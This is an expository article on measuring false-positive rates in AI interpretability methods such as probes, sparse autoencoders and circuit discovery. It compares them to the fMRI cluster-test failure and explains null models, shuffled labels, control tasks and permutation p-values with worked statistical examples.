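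Random networks fail the last condition because they don't solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. On a random three-layer network, the most flexible map reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the task with names, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and a flexible map reached 100% on random versions of every size.

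During the training of the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score followed the model's performance much more closely. The flexible map's high score on the random network was a false positive. The random network preserved the names, as it would for a probe, but the trained map supplied the algorithm that the method attributed to the network.

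The flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The ordinary test set contained new sentences but names from training, so it could not show that the map depended on those names.

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, but warn that even these sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction, noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also find spurious pathways. For example, one map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Limiting the maps to rotations can prevent such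 false positives, but these stricter maps also missed meaningful representations in harder tasks.

### What planted mechanisms measure

In a ground-truth testbed, researchers plant a mechanism or a set of features in a network and measure how much of it a method recovers. This avoids arguments over what a random network contains. The recovery score is equivalent to statistical power. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because a method that reported every mechanism in every network would recover all the planted ones.

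The formula for false findings in brain imaging shows how a higher false-alarm rate makes a method's reports less reliable. Suppose a method detects 95% of real mechanisms, and one in ten of the mechanisms researchers look for exists. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, 32% of its reports are false. Raising that rate to 50% makes 83% of them false but leaves the recovery score unchanged.

Recovery is still worth measuring because it exposes failures that other scores miss. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a popular SAE design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK's recovery fell to 43% when some directions were much more common than others, as in real models,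 which shows that the recovery score depends heavily on the assumptions used to build the artificial data.

For real language models, researchers sometimes use a well-studied circuit as the known answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six search algorithms on GPT-2 Small and compared their results with the published circuit for the task with names. One algorithm scored a perfect 1.000 for preserving the behaviour after researchers removed everything outside its circuit, but it found none of the published components. The algorithm that found the most, with a recall of 0.667, scored only 0.217 for preserving the behaviour. These scores come from one seed. The published circuit is also a product of interpretability research, so a mismatch may mean the algorithm found another working circuit.

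A testbed can also include networks with nothing planted, and the share of these in which the method reports a mechanism is its false-alarm rate. That rate applies to the kind of noise in the testbed, just as a cluster test's 5% false-positive rate applied to smooth Gaussian noise, and it may not hold for other kinds. In the artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues, for example, each direction switches on independently of the others, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

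Trained language models have properties that a simple testbed lacks. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single activation dimension carried 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while no dimension carried more than 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. This matters for tests of whether a direction lies within a group of directions that represent a concept, here moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as each model's activations and measured how strongly they overlapped with the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 5% of random directions scored above 0.26 in OLMo, 0.36 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

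A cutoff of 0.26 would therefore give the intended 5% false-alarm rate in OLMo but a far higher rate in Qwen. If the group contains Qwen's dominant dimension and the remaining variance is spread thinly, about four in five random directions would pass. Qwen's own cutoff of 0.92 avoids these false alarms, but the test then detects almost nothing, which is the problem Reblitz-Richardson reports. The evidence comes from one research programme and a few models, but it is enough to show that an error rate measured in one network may not hold in another. A network with Gaussian random weights probably lacks such dominant dimensions, so a low false-alarm rate there could be as misleading as FLAME1's low rate on resting scans.

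## Building an empirical null test on a trained network

Researchers can measure how often a method gives false positives on a trained network by testing it on randomly assigned labels. Suppose they assign 1,000 film reviews to group A or group B by coin flip, then use a probe to look for a difference between the groups in a language model's activations. The model may represent the reviews' sentiment, but it can't represent coin flips that happened after its training. Any significant difference the method reports is therefore a false positive.

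### The parallel with brain scans

This design copies the resting-state experiment, with the following counterparts:

| | fMRI cluster tests | Interpretability methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated null | Smooth Gaussian noise | An artificial network, or one with random weights |
| Real null data | A resting scan analysed for an invented task | A trained network analysed for a label or behaviour unrelated to it |
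| False positive | A significant cluster | A reported concept, direction or circuit |

The mapping from fMRI to interpretability is an argument by analogy. Cluster tests failed because real scans had statistical properties that the simulated noise lacked. For interpretability methods to fail in the same way, trained activations have to differ statistically from random ones, and the difference has to affect the methods. There is good evidence that they differ, but much less on how the difference affects error rates.

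### Extreme values and uneven variance

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer of the Pythia models during training. Extreme values were absent at the start and grew as training went on. By the end, the ratio reached 83 in the model with 14 million weights, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the one with 12 billion. *BERT Busters* (2021) trained a medium-sized version of the language model BERT and found that outliers emerged after about 50,000 steps.

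*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such outliers as present in every trained transformer examined so far. But it also cites a model with 1.4 billion weights that avoided the usual outliers because its developers chose a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

Training can also concentrate the variance in fewer directions. The effective rank measures this as

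exp(−Σ p_i · log p_i)

where p_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. The result is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if it is spread evenly. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports this measure for Qwen3-0.6B, whose layers have 1,024 dimensions. On the same time-series data, the average effective rank was about 440 with random weights and about 50 with trained ones. The researchers left out the first position in each sequence, where extreme values tend to sit, so those values probably don't explain the gap.

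*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found that untrained layers can already produce uneven activations, so training isn't the only source. In the model studied in *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), the variance became more evenly spread during training. A researcher can't assume which way training has changed a particular network, which is a reason to measure error rates in that network.

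### A concept test with a nominal error rate

The nearest counterpart to the fMRI result involves TCAV, a method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It tests whether an image classifier uses a concept, such as stripes, to recognise a class, such as zebras. A linear classifier learns to separate one layer's activations for striped images from those for random images, which gives a direction in that layer's activation space. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra".

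A meaningless direction should score 0.5 on average. To test a direction against this value, the researchers repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and run a two-sided t-test on the scores. Like any significance test, the t-test has a nominal error rate.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) ran the t-test on null data, made by shuffling the labels of the concept images so that the resulting directions were meaningless. The t-test gave false positives 100% of the time for the concepts the paper considered, while a permutation test gave none. The paper explains that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary.

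For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, and an average of 0.51 is already significantly different from 0.5. All 500 runs use the same concept images, so extra runs shrink the standard error without adding information about the concept. The rates of 100% and 0% cover only the concepts in that study, and a rate of 0% at a nominal 5% level may mean the permutation test was conservative.

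### A p-value from random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a more general test, which works for any method whose result can be expressed as a number T. For a probe, T might be accuracy on new examples, and for a circuit, how closely it reproduces the model's output. The researcher runs the method on the real network, then builds B null models and runs the whole method again on each. The p-value is

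p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the real network were another draw from the null models, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results, so it would land in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The added 1 counts the real result, so p can never be zero. If 3 of 100 null models match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

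The test is valid for any B, but B limits how small the p-value can get. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. This becomes a problem when researchers search many layers. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models. Researchers can use fewer by comparing the best layer of the real network with the best layer of each null model, just as the permutation test for brain scans kept only the largest cluster from each shuffle.

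The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each:

| Property predicted | Network | Null models | Layers that beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all weights random | none |
| Part of speech | BERT | all weights random | middle layers only |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | random layers, trained embeddings | final layers |

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, which is the comparison a less careful study would report. But no layer did significantly better than the random copies at a 5% threshold, meaning that at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the trained model at each layer. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger study might find a difference there.

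For parts of speech, the researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is available from the word itself and survives a pass through random layers. The test shows only that the other layers do not detectably improve on that baseline.

The third experiment revisited a claim that language models learn a map of the world. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so it is very reliable, but it is small compared with what the embeddings already explained.

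A significant result in this test shows that training contributed to the score. The test doesn't measure how often the method finds meaningless things in trained networks, because every null model has random weights in some or all of its layers. Shuffling the labels, which the paper also lists as a null, is closer to analyzing a resting scan with an invented task.

### Matching the null to the question

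The choice of null decides what a significant result means.

| Null | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | architecture and inputs | Did training contribute? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | information in single words | Did the layers add to the embeddings? |
| Rotated activations | distances between activations | Does the result depend on particular axes? |
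| Shuffled labels | trained network and inputs | Would the procedure also find meaningless labels? |
| Control task | one fixed label per word | Could the probe have memorised words? |
| Random directions | overall spread of activations | Would any typical direction do the same? |
| Random circuits | size of the circuit | Would any part this large do as well? |

Some combinations of null and method are useless. If the activations are rotated, a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights gets exactly the same score, because its weights can rotate to match, so it would never beat a rotation null, however good the finding.

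Rotations are informative when the claim is about specific axes or about a match between two networks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests maps that translate one language model's activations into another's. The researchers first accepted a map if either its reconstruction score or CKA, a common similarity measure, exceeded 0.5. Randomly rotating the map ruined the reconstruction but left CKA unchanged, because CKA compares the two sets of activations and ignores the map. The 0.5 rule accepted 12 of 20 null results. The researchers then changed an activation in one model, translated the change through the map, and checked whether the other model's output shifted in the same way. This check rejected every null and accepted all four genuine maps.

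Control tasks help check whether a powerful probe is learning the answers by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo, an early language model, and for an untrained network that starts from the same word representations.

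| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | Small neural network: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The two kinds of probe are equally accurate, but the neural network probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because it also scored 92.8% on the random labels for ELMo's first layer, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. The two nulls also support different conclusions about ELMo's second layer. Probes on that layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, which suggests that the layer has learned little about parts of speech. However, their higher selectivity suggests that they rely less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo learned.

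A control accuracy of 71% isn't a false-positive rate, because the activations do identify the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, after a probe that the researchers had judged selective on other evidence scored 74% on a control task.

Later control tasks preserve other kinds of structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it.

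*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, compared shuffled labels with random directions that matched the spread of the activations, and found shuffled labels to be the stricter null. A direction fitted to shuffled labels goes through the same procedure as the real one, so it also picks up any effect that the procedure creates.

### Random circuits and other tasks' circuits

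In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed significance tests for circuits and applied them to six published examples. Researchers had built two of these circuits into a network by hand. The other four came from trained transformers and continue a repeated sequence (induction), fill in a program's documentation (docstring), choose a later year (greater-than), and complete a sentence that contains two names.

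Three strict tests check whether a circuit is ideal. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other equally often. Independence requires the performance of the network without the circuit to be unrelated to that of the full model. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a connection from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
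|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Two names | fail | fail | fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the null hypothesis in both is that the circuit is ideal. A flawed circuit therefore passes if there is too little data to reveal the flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

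More lenient tests check whether a circuit beats at least 90% of all random circuits, using a sample of 100. To pass at the 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of them. The greater-than and two-names circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% as large.

Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random connections from elsewhere in the model. But the docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. For the greater-than and two names circuits, under one way of replacing the missing activations, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

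A random circuit is also a weak baseline. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models tell living things from objects, reports circuits that beat random connections by 86 to 94 percentage points in four models. Such a gap doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task, because some components matter for almost everything a model does.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a harder comparison. They found circuits for six tasks in each of five models, then removed each circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. Removing most circuits made of whole components damaged their own task more than removing random sets of the same size and type, but removing another task's circuit damaged it almost as much. The difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points with one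 search method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, though typically only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for one example were also in the circuit for the whole task.

A circuit found for a different task is closer to real null data than a random circuit is, because it comes from running the same search on the same trained network.

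### Measuring the error rate of a whole pipeline

Most of these studies use a null to judge one finding. Eklund and his co-workers used null data to judge the test itself, and a similar procedure for a trained network would be:

1. Fix the whole pipeline in advance, including the network, the layers, the inputs, the probe's settings, the correction for multiple tests and the rule for what counts as a finding.
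2. Generate a meaningless labeling of the inputs, with the same balance and the same dependence as the real labels.
3. Run the entire pipeline and record whether it reports at least one finding anywhere.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 labelings.
5. Compare the share of labelings that produced a finding with the nominal 5%. A valid test should give between 3.65% and 6.35%.
6. Repeat the experiment with other networks, layers and sample sizes, and check where the false findings fall.

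If 180 of the 1,000 labelings produce a finding, the error rate is 18%. The researcher can raise the cutoff until only 50 do and confirm the new cutoff on fresh labelings.

Step 3 has to include any search for the best result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled labels, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The best layer averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, which is too high to be explained by picking the best layer. But a researcher who picked the best layer and got 0.60 would be wrong to compare it with 0.5.

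The procedure takes little compute for probes, because the network processes the inputs only once and each new labeling requires only a new probe. It takes more if the pipeline already contains a permutation test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 100 prompts with 8,192 activations each, enough for a probe to fit any labels perfectly. It therefore scored the probe on held-out prompts and repeated the entire procedure with 200 shuffles per layer. Calibrating that test with 1,000 labelings would take about 200,000 repetitions per layer. A correct permutation test should keep its error rate at the intended level without calibration, so calibration is most useful for tests that rely on a formula or a fixed cutoff.

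Methods that don't use labels need a different kind of meaningless question. A researcher could run a circuit search on an arbitrary rule that links prompts to answers. To test descriptions of SAE latents, a researcher could shuffle the descriptions among the latents and count how many still pass the scoring test.

### Tokens from the same document

Step 2 requires labels with the same dependence as the real ones, and a hypothetical case shows why. A researcher has 1,000 tokens, 20 from each of 50 documents, and wants to know whether an SAE latent is more active in one group of documents than in another. A script randomly assigns 25 whole documents to each group, so the groups differ only by chance. Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, and the latent's activations on them have a correlation of 0.3.

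A test that treats the tokens as independent underestimates the variance of the difference between the groups by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

where m is the number of tokens per document and r the correlation. The 1,000 tokens carry only as much information as 149 independent ones. The test statistic varies √6.7, or 2.59, times as much as the test assumes. A one-sided 5% test rejects the null above 1.645, which is only 0.64 of the statistic's true standard deviations. Noise exceeds that about 26% of the time.

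| Tokens per document | One-sided error rate | Two-sided error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 19% |
| 20 | 26% | 45% |
| 100 | 38% | 72% |

If the researcher calibrates this test by shuffling the labels token by token, each document will contain tokens from both groups. The shared topic then largely cancels out, and the test gives false positives about 5% of the time. The researcher would then accept a test that gives false positives 26% of the time when the labels belong to whole documents. Simulated Gaussian noise misled fMRI researchers in much the same way, because it lacked the dependence that caused the errors.

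*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) makes the same point about comparing word frequencies between collections of text, and recommends sampling whole documents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead treats all of a model's answers to one prompt as one unit. For one of its measurements, treating the answers as independent would have exaggerated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. It shuffles labels only within layers, because heads in the same layer share their inputs.

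Shuffling can also preserve known confounders. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed for word categories and shuffled the labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. A probe that had only learned to recognise common words would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Correct shuffling often shows how little data a study has. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and shuffles the diagnoses of whole participants. A probe distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from another form of dementia had an area under the ROC curve of 0.670. With shuffled diagnoses, the area averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the p-value was 0.099, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The same network reached 0.860 in distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy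 people, with a p-value of 0.0099.

### Objections and limits

Many interpretability methods, such as saliency maps and circuit faithfulness scores, have no nominal error rate to compare with the measured one. Researchers can still use null labelings to choose a cutoff, and then report the false positive rate at that cutoff. A few methods do have a nominal rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations but no link to the outcome. This control depends on how well the copies match the real correlations, which researchers could check with null data.

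*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that exploratory work doesn't need a significance test. A researcher who browses a model's latents for ideas would lose a lot of time by testing each one. When the researcher turns an idea into a claim, a test becomes necessary, and it should use new data because the old data suggested the idea.

A null test also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. In a small example from the same paper, an input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both would beat a random network, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. Intervening on the nodes does separate them from the full circuit. If a researcher forces A to 1, the full network always outputs 1, but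 the circuit with only B still outputs X. If the researcher forces B to 1, the circuit with only A fails in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

An explanation can pass a null test and still be wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment on SAE latents from two Pythia models. The researchers linked each latent to the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the link if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 null latents they tried. But removing a latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting the linked token in particular for only 45% of the accepted latents, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

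The rule is therefore informative, but more than half of the links it accepted lacked causal support. Some of these links may still be correct, since other parts of the model can compensate for a missing latent. The null check also had only 16 independent trials, so although it produced no false positives, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%.
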